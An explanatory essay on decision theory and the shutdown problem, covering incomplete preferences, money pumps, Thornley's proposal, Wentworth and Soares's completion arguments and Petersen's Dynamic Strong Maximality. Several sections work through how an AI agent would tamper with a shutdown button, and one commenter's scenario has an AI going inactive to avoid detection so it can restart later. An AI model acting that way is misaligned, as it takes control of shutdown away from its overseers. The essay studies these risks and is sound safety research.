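# Trammelling: whether agents with incomplete preferences come to act as if their preferences were complete

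## Incomplete preferences and why anyone wants an AI to have them

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. An agent has complete preferences if, given any two options, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Its preferences are incomplete if it does neither for at least one pair. Trammelling happens when an agent starts with incomplete preferences but, through the choices it makes over time, comes to act as if they were complete.

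Whether trammelling happens matters to a proposal in AI safety by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants to train AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down. Nate Soares, John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that a capable agent will not keep such preferences. Sami Petersen has answered with theorems meant to show that it can, and Thornley holds that any completion that does occur leaves the agent willing to accept shutdown. They all draw on an older debate among philosophers and economists about whether a rational agent has to rank all its options.

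### Indifference and preferential gaps

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines preferences using the relation "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. It is indifferent if each is at least as preferred as the other, and it has a preferential gap between them if neither is. Gustafsson points out that, without some further test, it is hard to see what practical difference there is between indifference and a gap, because the agent would behave the same if every indifference were relabelled as a gap.

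Making one option slightly better or worse can show whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a preferential gap. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) compares two cases. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills will be indifferent, since an extra dollar in either pot would make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B) may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar or costs a dollar. If A− is the egg less a dollar, the agent has a gap when it has no preference between A and B, and none between A− and B, but prefers A to A−.

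No utility function can represent these preferences among A, A− and B. A utility function u gives each option a number, and the agent prefers whichever option has the higher number. Having no preference between A and B, or between A− and B, would require u(A) = u(B) = u(A−). But the agent prefers A to A−, which requires u(A) > u(A−).

In general, a utility function exists only if lack of preference is transitive: if the agent has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z, it must have none between X and Z. This is also enough if the set of options is finite and strict preferences are transitive, because one can then sort the options into tiers, with no preference within a tier, and number the tiers from the bottom. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, state the condition another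 way: if the agent prefers X to Y, then for any third option Z it must prefer X to Z or Z to Y. The agent's preferences about the wedding album violate this condition, because it prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar but does not prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg less a dollar.

Completeness is one of the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which underlies the standard picture of a rational agent as a maximiser of expected utility. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and he doubted it even as a standard for rational people. Lederman (2023) quotes the passage in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*.

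### A money pump

The usual argument for completeness is that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off. A money pump is a series of choices that leaves an agent with something worse, by its own ranking, than it could have had. In the classic version, the agent's preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson imagines a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The professor pays the dean $20 for each swap and ends up back with contract A, $60 poorer.

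The simplest pump for gaps, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, has two steps. At step one the agent can take A or go on. If it goes on, it chooses at step two between B and A−. Suppose it considers the steps one at a time. It has no preference between A and B, so it may go on. It also has no preference between B and A−, so it may take A−. It then has the egg less a dollar when it could have had the egg. The plan "go on, then take A−" is dominated, meaning that the agent strictly prefers another available plan.

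The professor wants every swap he makes, so his preferences force him into the loss, whereas the egg-owner's preferences only allow a loss, because the egg-owner could have chosen differently at either step without going against any of them. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing. He concedes that it makes a poor swindle, since the victim may stop at B, in which case the swindler has only swapped an album for an egg. Still, nobody would call an agent fully competent if its preferences allow it to make such losses. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, therefore asks for immunity both to losses that an agent's preferences compel and to losses that they merely allow.

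How vulnerable the agent is to such losses depends on how it chooses over time. A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make, which is how the egg-owner lost a dollar. A sophisticated agent reasons backward, predicting what it would do at the last step and using that prediction to choose at the step before. Here it can't predict its choice at step two, because the gap in its preferences means it might take either option. Gustafsson handles this with a rule of precaution, under which the agent takes A at once because going on might end in A−, which is worse than A, and cannot end in anything the agent prefers to A.

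That gets the agent past the two-step pump, but not past a longer one. Suppose the gap also survives two small losses on the egg (A−−) or one on the album (B−), and let there be four steps:

1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Choose between A and B−.

The agent reasons backward from step four, where it might take either option. At step three, going on therefore risks B− and offers nothing the agent prefers to B, so it would take B. At step two, the choice is in effect between A−− and B. The agent has a preferential gap between these, so it might choose either. At step one, going on risks A−− and offers nothing the agent prefers to A−, so it takes A−, although it could have had A by going on every time and then choosing A. An agent that reasons backward with precaution cannot avoid this money pump, and Gustafsson bases his argument for completeness on the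 pump.

A resolute agent avoids being pumped by choosing an undominated plan at the start and keeping to it at every later step. In the two-step pump, it plans to end up with either A or B. If it planned on B, it takes B at step two and turns down A−, even though it has no preference between them. Thornley recommends a policy with much the same effect, under which the agent never chooses an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. He shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the whole series of choices.

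Gustafsson thinks that resoluteness is irrational. By step two A is gone, and having passed it up is a sunk cost that should have no bearing on the choice between B and A−. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that an engineer need not care whether resoluteness is rational, only whether training can produce an agent that makes plans and sticks to them, which seems possible. The reply seems right for predicting what machines will do. But anyone who watched only step two would see a resolute agent that had planned to get B choose it over A− every time, and would conclude that the agent prefers B.

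### Keep what you have, or choose at random

So far, "no preference" has meant only that the agent may choose either option. Wentworth and Thornley differ on what it then does. Wentworth uses the status-quo reading, in which an agent with no preference between two things refuses to trade whichever it has for the other. Thornley uses the random reading, in which an agent lacks a preference between X and Y if it would choose between them by chance, and prefers X if it would choose X every time.

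In the two-step pump, a myopic agent that already holds A and follows the status-quo reading declines to swap it for B, so it never reaches step two and loses nothing. A myopic agent that tosses a fair coin at each gap ends up with A− one time in four.

Both readings have problems. Thornley notes that some sets of options contain no obvious status quo, so the instruction to keep what you have gives no guidance there. Random choice is easy to mistake for error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she may choose differently when offered the same pair again.

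A more serious problem is that an agent might choose at random between two options and still be willing to give something up to get one rather than the other. Wentworth (2023), in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, sets the random reading aside because shutdown depends on that willingness. Thornley, replying beneath the post, expects random choice and unwillingness to give things up to occur together in artificial agents, as they do in people. An agent trained to choose at random between two outcomes would then also tend not to spend resources on shifting the odds between them. He calls this a hypothesis, and if it is wrong, training an agent to choose at random may not give it the trait that matters for shutdown.

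### Preference by committee

Wentworth's status-quo reading goes back to his essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), which treats gaps in preferences as a normal feature of well-functioning systems. Its example is an agent that likes any topping better than plain cheese pizza, and likes pepperoni and mushroom together better than either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it prefers whichever it already has. Assigning 1 to pepperoni and 2 to mushroom would fit no better than the reverse, and either assignment would suggest a hidden preference that the agent does not have.

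A committee is a better model of the pizza agent. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushroom, and a trade goes through only if neither member loses by it. Both approve a move from plain cheese to anything else. The pepperoni member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes swapping back. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is the smallest number of separate scales such that one option beats another exactly when it is higher on all of them. The pizza agent needs two members. The number is always finite for a finite set of options, but may be infinite for an infinite set.

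Gaps of this sort also account for path dependence, where an agent's preferences depend on how it reached its current state. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if "New York" is split into two states, one for each route. The traveller cannot trade one of these states for the other, and so has no preference between them. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, whose hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. They will never vote to redistribute it, and the market as a whole has no utility function, even though economists treat markets as the standard example of a system that nobody can exploit.

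In 2019 Wentworth concluded from this that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without needlessly losing anything it values. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* after Soares persuaded Wentworth that the committee members could do better by making deals with one another.

### Why shutdown calls for a gap

The shutdown problem is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent with complete preferences has trouble meeting the second requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem on this difficulty. Under conditions that include backward reasoning and no aversion to tampering as such, an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press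 the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if the two are exactly tied, and the slightest improvement to either breaks the tie. Incomplete preferences allow a gap, which is a lack of preference that persists despite such improvements.

Wentworth has a short argument that the behaviour people want from such an AI already implies a gap. Let A and A− now be a better and a worse outcome with the button unpressed, and B an outcome with it pressed. A useful AI will spend resources to get from A− to A. A safe one will not spend resources to move between B and either of the other two, so the preferences have the same structure as in the example of the egg and the album.

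A utility function can't explain the agent's refusals to move the button, even if each move loses the agent a little value. Suppose A is worth ten units more than A− to the agent, and moving the button either way loses it one unit. If the agent had a utility function u, its refusal to move from A− to B would mean that u(B) − 1 is at most u(A−), and its refusal to move from B to A would mean that u(A) − 1 is at most u(B). Together these make A worth at most two units more than A−, which contradicts the ten-unit difference. The gap here is in the agent's revealed preferences, which an observer infers from its behaviour given an assumed choice rule. Several rankings may fit the same behaviour, but as long as preferences are transitive, every one of them contains a gap.

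Thornley proposes building the gap in deliberately, by training agents to have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length. An ordinary gap closes if one option improves enough, since anyone would prefer the egg if enough money came with it. But no gain, however large, should make Thornley's agent prefer a longer life to a shorter one. He offers this as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed to make an AI do what they want and have also failed to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Those two goals depend on complicated human wishes, whereas a lack of preference about length is simple enough that training might plausibly instil it. It is meant to hold even for an AI that cares only about paperclips.

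Some researchers doubt that a gap is the right tool. Benavoli and colleagues would give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other goal. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down is itself evidence that something is going wrong, and that an agent that cares at all about human wishes would act on it. This is an argument against the claim that shutdown is hard in general, but a much weaker one against a backstop for agents that don't care. Thorstad also describes a simple game where a longer life would let the agent collect more coins. An agent with Thornley's preferences still chooses at random between the short life and the long one, however many coins it forgoes. This is a real loss, but it is difficult to see how an agent could be both eager to run longer and neutral about shutdown.

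This is useful only if the gap lasts. The worry is that an agent good enough at avoiding losses will gradually fill in its gaps, until it ranks shutting down against carrying on as it would any other pair of options. Petersen named this the Trammelling Concern. The word had no earlier technical use ("I made it up", he wrote in the comments under Wentworth's post). When someone there asked about its etymology, the best guess was that it came from the trammel, a kind of fishing net.

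## The case that incomplete preferences will be completed

Soares objected that the committee in Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* passes up gains, even though nobody can money-pump it. Suppose someone refuses to trade one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuses to trade one pepper for two mushrooms. He loses nothing, but making both trades would have gained him a mushroom. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that any AI powerful enough to be dangerous would take such gains. He wrote up his argument with Wentworth as a dialogue, and Wentworth agreed that it represented his side fairly.

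### Alice and Bob

The dialogue imagines a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, each of whom can veto a trade. Two offers arrive:

1. Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms.
2. Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they had let both through, Bob would have the same number of mushrooms as before (2 − 2 = 0) and Alice would have two more peppers (3 − 1 = 2). Alice could then give one to Bob, so that each had one more pepper than before. Wentworth thought it was a theorem that markets pass up gains like this. Soares replied that this holds only for traders who reason badly, since anyone who saw the extra peppers would try hard to set up a side deal.

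Side deals aren't essential. Suppose Alice and Bob cannot trade with each other, but know that the market will receive one of two equally likely offers. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they wait to see the offer, whoever stands to lose the dollar will veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1). One of them will lose a dollar, so the agreement has to hold even after they see the offer. Soares thinks that sufficiently good reasoners would keep to it without a contract.

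Wentworth asked how the traders would decide who gets what. They can't maximise their total utility, because each trader's utility function has an arbitrary scale, which leaves no common unit for adding them up. Soares agreed that utility functions alone don't determine the split, and assumed in addition that the traders share some idea of fairness. For example, they might aim to give each trader a result halfway between that trader's best and worst deals, which rescaling the utilities doesn't change. So his argument works only if the traders can make side payments or agree on a joint policy, and don't lose the gain by quarrelling over it.

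Wentworth conceded the point about smart agents but kept the earlier view as a description of most real systems. The pancreas and the thalamus will not start trading energy with each other, and even the best financial markets consist of traders who coordinate poorly. Soares readily agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. This does little to protect the shutdown proposal, which has to work for machines that are much better than bodily organs at spotting gains.

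### Two swaps that the agent would refuse separately

Wentworth and Lorell applied this reasoning to incomplete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?*, and Wentworth restated it for the shutdown problem in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. As before, the agent has a gap between B, where the button is pressed, and both A1 and A2, where it is unpressed. It prefers A2 to A1. It currently expects A1 with probability 40%, A2 with 10% and B with 50%.

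Now suppose it can interfere with the button. If it is heading for A1, it has one chance to switch to B by getting the button pressed. If it is heading for B, it has one chance to switch to A2 by preventing the press. On the status-quo reading of a gap, it would turn down either swap if it considered that swap alone. But it could commit in advance to swapping A1 for B with probability 3/4, and B for A2 with probability 3/5.

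| Outcome | Before | Moves out | Moves in | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| A2 | 10% | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

B is exactly as likely as before, and a 30% chance of A1 has become a 30% chance of A2. The agent prefers this without having to compare B with anything.

The agent can do better still by always swapping A1 for B, and swapping B for A2 four times in five. It then gets A2 half the time, B half the time and A1 never. This behaviour would fit a utility function that gives A2 and B a value of 1 and A1 a value of 0. The agent did not rank B against A1 at first, but now acts as if B were better.

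One commenter asked why this matters if the overall chance of a press stays the same. It matters because the button exists so that people can choose when to press it. Suppose that, without interference, B happens exactly when people decide to press. Under the commitments in the table, when people want the button pressed, the agent stops them three times in five. When they want it left alone, the agent causes a press three times in five (30 of the 50 percentage points). So the button is more likely to be pressed when people don't want it to be than when they do. Wentworth therefore wants an agent that never causes switches between pressed and unpressed, even if they cancel out, and suspects that a solution will have to deal with causation as well as probabilities.

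### From a committee to a single agent

The bargain is easy to understand if the agent really is a committee. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth models the shutdown agent as two subagents. One always prefers the button unpressed, the other always prefers it pressed, and each cares how good the outcomes are when the button is in the state it prefers. The "unpressed" subagent would veto a swap from A1 to B, and the "pressed" subagent would veto a swap from B to A2. Neither has reason to veto the two swaps together, since the "unpressed" subagent gains and the "pressed" subagent gets B as often as before.

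An AI's incomplete preferences can be described as those of a committee of subagents, but the AI need not contain any subagents to do the bargaining. In reply, Wentworth conjectures that wherever the subagents would trade with one another, a single agent with the same preferences would commit in advance to act in the same way. He adds, "I've never worked through the math on that, though."

Another commenter there argues that even without literal subagents, a single agent could notice that there are several ways to complete its preferences, and that by trading these off against one another it could get more resources without doing worse on any of them. In the commenter's example, which involves no probabilities, an agent has A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A+, which it prefers to A. If it refuses the first trade because of the gap in its preferences between A and B, it misses a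 sure gain. If it foresees both trades, it will accept B to get A+. In the shutdown case, an AI might let itself go inactive to avoid detection, having arranged to start up again in better conditions. The commenter expects that an agent that kept missing such gains would notice this and modify itself to stop.

The 40/10/50 example also gives the conjecture some support. Suppose the swaps are free, and the agent ranks two mixtures of outcomes only if B is equally likely in both. Its plan sets one probability for swapping A1 for B and another for swapping B for A2. If both are below 1, the agent can raise them together, adding five percentage points to the first for every four it adds to the second. B stays as likely as before and A2 replaces some of A1, so the original plan was dominated. Leaving the button alone is one of these dominated plans. The undominated plans are those that give at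 least one swap a probability of 1. An agent that avoids dominated plans will therefore interfere with the button here, whether or not it has subagents.

The example gives a reason to expect tampering but falls short of the conjecture, because a single agent might not settle on the committee's bargain. The "unpressed" subagent would never agree to a plan to always swap A1 for B and never swap back, which would raise the chance of B to 90%. But that plan is undominated too, so a single agent could choose it.

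### What the argument assumes

The agent needs opportunities both to cause and to prevent button presses, and using them must take few resources. If preventing a press uses up resources that the agent would also have valued after a press, some of the B outcomes get worse, and the new mixture may no longer be better by the agent's own ranking. Thornley's reply to the argument relies on this.

The agent must also have a good idea of the probabilities. Suppose it makes the commitments in the table, but the true starting chances are 40% for A1, 30% for A2 and 30% for B. The chance of B then rises to 42%, and the agent may not prefer the result. To keep the chance of B exactly the same, it will usually also need to randomise or do something equivalent, such as making a swap on some days and not on others. The commenter's route from A through B to A+ doesn't require probabilities or randomising,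 but it does require a second trade that the agent can count on.

Finally, the agent has to keep its commitments, which a resolute agent can already do. Once the agent knows that it is heading for A1, switching to B is no improvement by its own ranking. The benefit comes in the other case, where it was heading for B and gets A2. Alice and Bob have the same difficulty, since whoever loses the dollar would rather back out. Keeping the commitment is easier for the single agent, because it has no preference between A1 and B and so never has to act against a preference.

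Petersen thinks the argument also assumes an avoidable choice rule, under which the agent looks only one step ahead and departs from a default only for something it prefers. Wentworth later became "reasonably optimistic" that the problem has a solution, but maintains that changing the choice rule is not enough by itself, because the agent's revealed preferences must still contain a gap. It is easy to build a fairly stupid agent with such a gap, so the challenge is to build a capable one that keeps it in a rich environment. Wentworth also suspects that training works against this, because a single-number reward presumably cannot encourage a gap.

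### Later work by Wentworth, Lorell and Soares

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell tried to make the bargaining harmless. Their AI consists of two subagents, each with a veto. One plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the other as if it will certainly be pressed, whatever the AI does, so neither has a reason to try to influence the button. Each is willing to bet all its control over the AI's later actions on the state of the button, because each is sure it will win. When the state becomes known, the subagent that was right takes control.

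The design doesn't avoid completion. Wentworth and Lorell say in the comments that if the argument of *Why Not Subagents?* generalises, the two subagents should combine into some sort of expected utility maximiser. The probability it assigns to a press would mostly reflect each subagent's bargaining power rather than evidence about what people will do. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would therefore bet that the button has nothing to do with whether a person is pressing it, and could lose money to anyone who knew better. Wentworth and Lorell also admit that bets with outside agents might give the AI a reason to interfere with the button after all.

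Their next contribution, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), is about an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps. Nothing happens by chance, only the final state has any value, and the argument doesn't use trades or money pumps. Some ways of behaving are optimal only if all the final states have the same value. For example, suppose an agent can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. Staying in a state is optimal only if no other state is more valuable, so the agent's behavior is optimal only if all states are equally valuable.

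This agent behaves just as the status-quo reading prescribes for options with gaps between them. The post does not discuss incomplete preferences, but applying its reasoning to the shutdown agent gives the earlier result that no utility function can explain both refusing to move the button and paying to get from A1 to A2. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that arguments of this kind apply to an agent's revealed preferences, whatever its internal preferences may be.

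The theorem is weaker support for completion than it may seem, because it tests behaviour against a single scale of values, which an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have. Such an agent can fail this test without having chosen something it ranks below another available option. Showing that it did make such a choice still requires something like the two swaps, which depend on probabilities, and the theorem leaves those out.

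Soares has since made a more general case with Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, in the online material for their 2025 book. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces parts of it. They argue that solving hard problems requires finding ways around obstacles, and that an AI good at this will also find ways around the limits its developers set. They report that MIRI held workshops on how to design an AI that would switch from one utility function to another when a button was pressed, without trying to cause or prevent the press, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. The excerpts do not mention incomplete preferences. The failed search is some evidence that the shutdown problem is hard, but because it concerned agents with utility functions, it gives little evidence about whether an agent without a utility function would keep the gaps in its preferences.

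## Petersen's case that losses can be avoided without completing preferences

Petersen attributes the missed gains to how the agent chooses. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he describes the agent in *Why Not Subagents?* as one that looks only one step ahead, treats any later choice as some default outcome, and keeps what it has when it faces a preferential gap, so it never trades A for B and then B for A+. An agent with the same preferences could do better by planning ahead, so Petersen keeps the gaps and changes the choice rule.

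### Dynamic Strong Maximality

The usual rule for choosing with incomplete preferences is maximality, which permits an option if the agent strictly prefers no available option to it. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a stricter rule, Strong Maximality. The agent removes every option it ranks strictly below another, then removes any option it finds exactly as good as a removed one, and repeats this until it can remove no more.

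Suppose an agent prefers X to Z and is indifferent between Y and Z, but has a gap between X and Y. Maximality permits both X and Y. Strong Maximality permits only X, because the agent is indifferent between Y and Z and rejects Z in favor of X. The two rules can differ only when preferences are not transitive, as in this case. Strong Maximality, which is Bradley's rule, is meant for agents that satisfy a weaker condition than transitivity called Suzumura consistency, which forbids only those cycles of preference that contain at least one strict preference. Bradley proves that the rule always permits at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition.

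Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies to plans. A plan fixes what the agent will do at every point it might reach, including after each chance event. At any point, DSM permits a plan if it passes two tests:

1. The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
2. No other plan that passes the first test was more choiceworthy earlier. In other words, the agent did not previously rule this plan out while permitting one of its current rivals.

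In the two-step pump with the egg and the album, the agent may at first plan to get A or B, but not A−. If it goes on to the second step, it must choose between B and A−, and both pass the first test because the agent prefers neither to the other. A− fails the second test because the agent had already ruled out A− but not B. Petersen stresses that the second test only breaks ties, so DSM never tells an agent to act against a preference.

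If a tree offers either A at once or a later choice between A+ and B, DSM rules out A because A+ is available. The agent must therefore go on, but it may then take either A+ or B. In Gustafsson's four-step pump, DSM likewise permits only the plans that end in A or B.

### What the theorems guarantee

Petersen proves that DSM protects several kinds of agents, which differ in how they choose over time. The simplest is a naive agent, which at each step picks a plan it currently finds acceptable and starts on it, without considering whether it will follow through. If this agent knows its decision tree, a plan that DSM permits at the start stays permissible for as long as the agent can still follow it, and DSM never later permits a plan it ruled out at the start. The agent therefore never ends up with an outcome it ranks below another it could have had.

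The same holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For a sophisticated agent, which reasons backward, the result holds without this condition, even in puzzles where a predictor arranges the agent's options based on a forecast of its choices. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, because they keep to their original plan by definition.

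Sophisticated agents do need DSM, though. Ordinary backward reasoning cannot continue past a preferential gap, because it cannot predict which option the agent will choose there. Splitting, a remedy from the literature, solves the whole problem once for each option the agent might take and then compares the solutions. This already improves on Gustafsson's rule of precaution. In the four-step pump, splitting produces plans ending in A−, A and B, and the final comparison removes A−.

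Petersen proves that splitting with Strong Maximality can still fail, because backward reasoning compares options only locally. Suppose, with X, Y and Z as before, that the agent can take Y at once or go on to choose between X and Z. Reasoning backward, it discards Z in favour of X. It then compares X with Y, finds a gap and permits both. If Z had still been an option, Strong Maximality would have removed Y too. The second test in DSM covers everything that was available at the start, so it rules out Y.

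To handle gambles, Petersen represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. One plan is at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility, and the agent has a gap between two plans when the functions disagree about which is better. The theorems also assume that the agent's preferences don't change over time. The theorems set no limit on the number of choices or options, which matters because Wentworth had suspected that counterexamples with small decision trees work only by leaving out trades that would be available in a richer world.

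Petersen has since written a journal article on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the article characterises the most permissive choice rule of this kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

### When permissible options disappear

An agent could avoid every dominated plan and still fill in the gaps in its preferences in the process. Petersen defines trammelling as what happens when repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options. Whether trammelling occurs under DSM depends on what the agent knows about its decision tree.

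Petersen and Eric Chen argue that there is no trammelling if the agent knows the decision tree, or at least has probabilities for the forms it might take. They support this part of the case with a conceptual argument rather than a theorem. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way. The egg-owner who goes on and then refuses A− is in the same position. DSM had ruled out A− before the first step, so refusing it at step two removes nothing that was permissible at the start.

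The argument doesn't work for an agent that has never considered some of the options it will later face, because its original plan could not have covered them. Petersen does have theorems for this case. If the decision tree turns out to be larger than the agent thought but contains no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. For example, if an agent that has chosen B over A discovers that it can still swap back, both A and B remain permissible.

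New outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose the agent chooses the album over the egg, unaware that any further choice will follow. It is then unexpectedly offered the egg less a dollar in exchange for the album. The agent has no preference between these two. But Petersen extends DSM so that the agent looks back over the enlarged tree and never takes an option worse than one it knew it could have had. Because it passed up the egg, it must refuse the egg less a dollar. It therefore reliably keeps the album, as if it preferred the album to the egg less a dollar.

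Petersen shows that this has a limit. He sorts outcomes into comparability classes, where the agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they are in the same class. However the tree grows, the agent stays free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, namely the best outcomes in each class. If several of these are available at once, DSM never requires the agent to take one rather than another.

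Outcomes divide into such classes only if comparability is transitive, and many ordinary preferential gaps violate this condition. For example, someone may be unable to compare the egg with the album, but able to compare either with the egg plus a million dollars. The theorem fits Thornley's proposal better, because the gaps in that proposal are meant to remain however much either outcome is improved.

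Even there, the bound seems weaker than the shutdown problem requires. In Wentworth's example, the unpressed outcomes A1 and A2 form one class and the pressed outcome B forms another. Petersen's result ensures that the agent may still choose either A2 or B, but it doesn't preserve the gap between A1 and B. If the agent comes to always choose B over A1, its behaviour will fit the same complete ranking that the two button swaps produced.

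Petersen leaves out agents that are both unaware of part of their tree and facing chance events, but he suspects that including them would not change the main conclusions. For readers who doubt the conceptual argument, he notes that the theorems about unaware agents can be adapted to agents that know their tree.

### Permissible plans and actual behaviour

Wentworth's main objection is that Petersen's definition of trammelling makes his results irrelevant. As Wentworth understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one of several permissible plans at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen doesn't count this as trammelling, because several plans were permissible beforehand. Wentworth says this "just frontloads all the trammelling". An agent with a shutdown button might settle on a plan that ensures someone presses it, or on one that ensures nobody can.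 The people in charge of the button care about what the agent does, so it helps them little that the agent could have chosen another plan.

Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and he relies on the further conditions in Thornley's proposal for the rest. He uses permissibility only to argue that an agent has no reason to shift probability from one permissible outcome to another. It would have a reason to do so if only the second outcome were permissible.

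He also denies that the agent's preferences are complete from the start. Suppose it chooses from A, A+ and B, and takes B. This doesn't show that it prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ if it faced the same options again. The only complete ranking that permits both choices makes A+ and B equally good. Now suppose the options are A+, B and B+, where B+ is a slightly better version of B. If A+ and B were equally good, B+ would be better than A+, and the agent would be certain to take B+. But it may take A+, so no complete ranking fits its choices in both cases, while incomplete preferences do.

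When a commenter asked how this would work within a single decision tree, Petersen gave an example where the agent chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both choices. The agent may end up with B+ and B. An observer who treated A and B+ as equally good would wrongly rule this out. If they were equally good, A would be better than B because B+ is better than B. A+ would then also be better than B, and the agent would have to take A+ at the second choice.

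Petersen grants that an observer can always explain a decision after the fact in several ways. The commenter objected that if a complete ranking could have produced any given decision, "then let's just build that complete agent". Petersen's examples answer the claim that a DSM agent has a complete ranking, because anyone who assumed one would make wrong predictions about its other choices. They answer Wentworth less well, because an agent that might follow any of several plans is hard to predict but will still tamper with the button if all of those plans involve tampering.

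Observers may also struggle to tell from behaviour whether an agent's preferences have gaps. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) find in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that testing whether someone's choices fit a preference ranking becomes computationally hard once the ranking may be incomplete.

Wentworth eventually rephrased his question, asking whether a DSM agent can have a gap in its revealed preferences without artificial limits on its abilities or environment. In the comments under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Petersen answered that it can, because there will always be several relevant options among which DSM doesn't force a choice.

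The case of trading A for B and then B for A+ shows why this may not settle the matter. Suppose the button is pressed in B but not in A or A+. The agent starts with A, and the trades are free. DSM permits it to stop at B or continue to A+, but not to stay at A. A commenter objected that the agent therefore reliably gives up A for B, even though it prefers neither to the other. Petersen replied that DSM requires neither A+ nor B, so the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. That is correct, but every plan that DSM permits here begins with the agent getting the button pressed.

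### DSM and the two button swaps

Wentworth suggested in 2023 that he or Petersen should work through what a DSM agent would do when offered the two button swaps. Petersen had asked for worked examples like this. Neither followed up in that thread, but the calculation is short.

Start from the same 40/10/50 chances of A1, A2 and B, and the same commitments to swap. For any utility function u, the expected utilities are:

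- leaving the button alone: 0.4 u(A1) + 0.1 u(A2) + 0.5 u(B)
- making the swaps: 0.1 u(A1) + 0.4 u(A2) + 0.5 u(B)

The difference is 0.3 × (u(A2) − u(A1)), since u(B) cancels out. The swaps therefore have higher expected utility under every utility function that ranks A2 above A1, whatever the value of u(B). The agent strictly prefers swapping, so DSM rules out leaving the button alone.

DSM permits only the plans in which the agent makes at least one of the swaps whenever it can, so it also rules out this pair of commitments.

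| How often A1 → B | How often B → A2 | A1 | A2 | B | Does DSM permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 40% | 10% | 50% | No |
| 3 in 4 | 3 in 5 | 10% | 40% | 50% | No |
| Always | 4 in 5 | 0% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Always | Always | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| Never | Always | 40% | 60% | 0% | Yes |
| Always | Never | 0% | 10% | 90% | Yes |

None of this contradicts Petersen's theorems. The agent avoids dominated plans, and a wide range of plans remains permissible, from one where the button is never pressed to one where it is pressed nine times in ten. No single utility function would permit both extremes, so the agent's preferences are still incomplete in Petersen's sense. His theorems about trammelling also don't cover trees with chance events, for which he relies on the conceptual argument.

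But Wentworth's worry is also confirmed. Each permissible plan, on its own, is the best plan according to some utility function, and in each one the agent interferes with the button. Petersen's diagnosis doesn't help here, because the agent looks ahead and has no default to stick to. Because DSM is good at finding gains, it rules out leaving the button alone.

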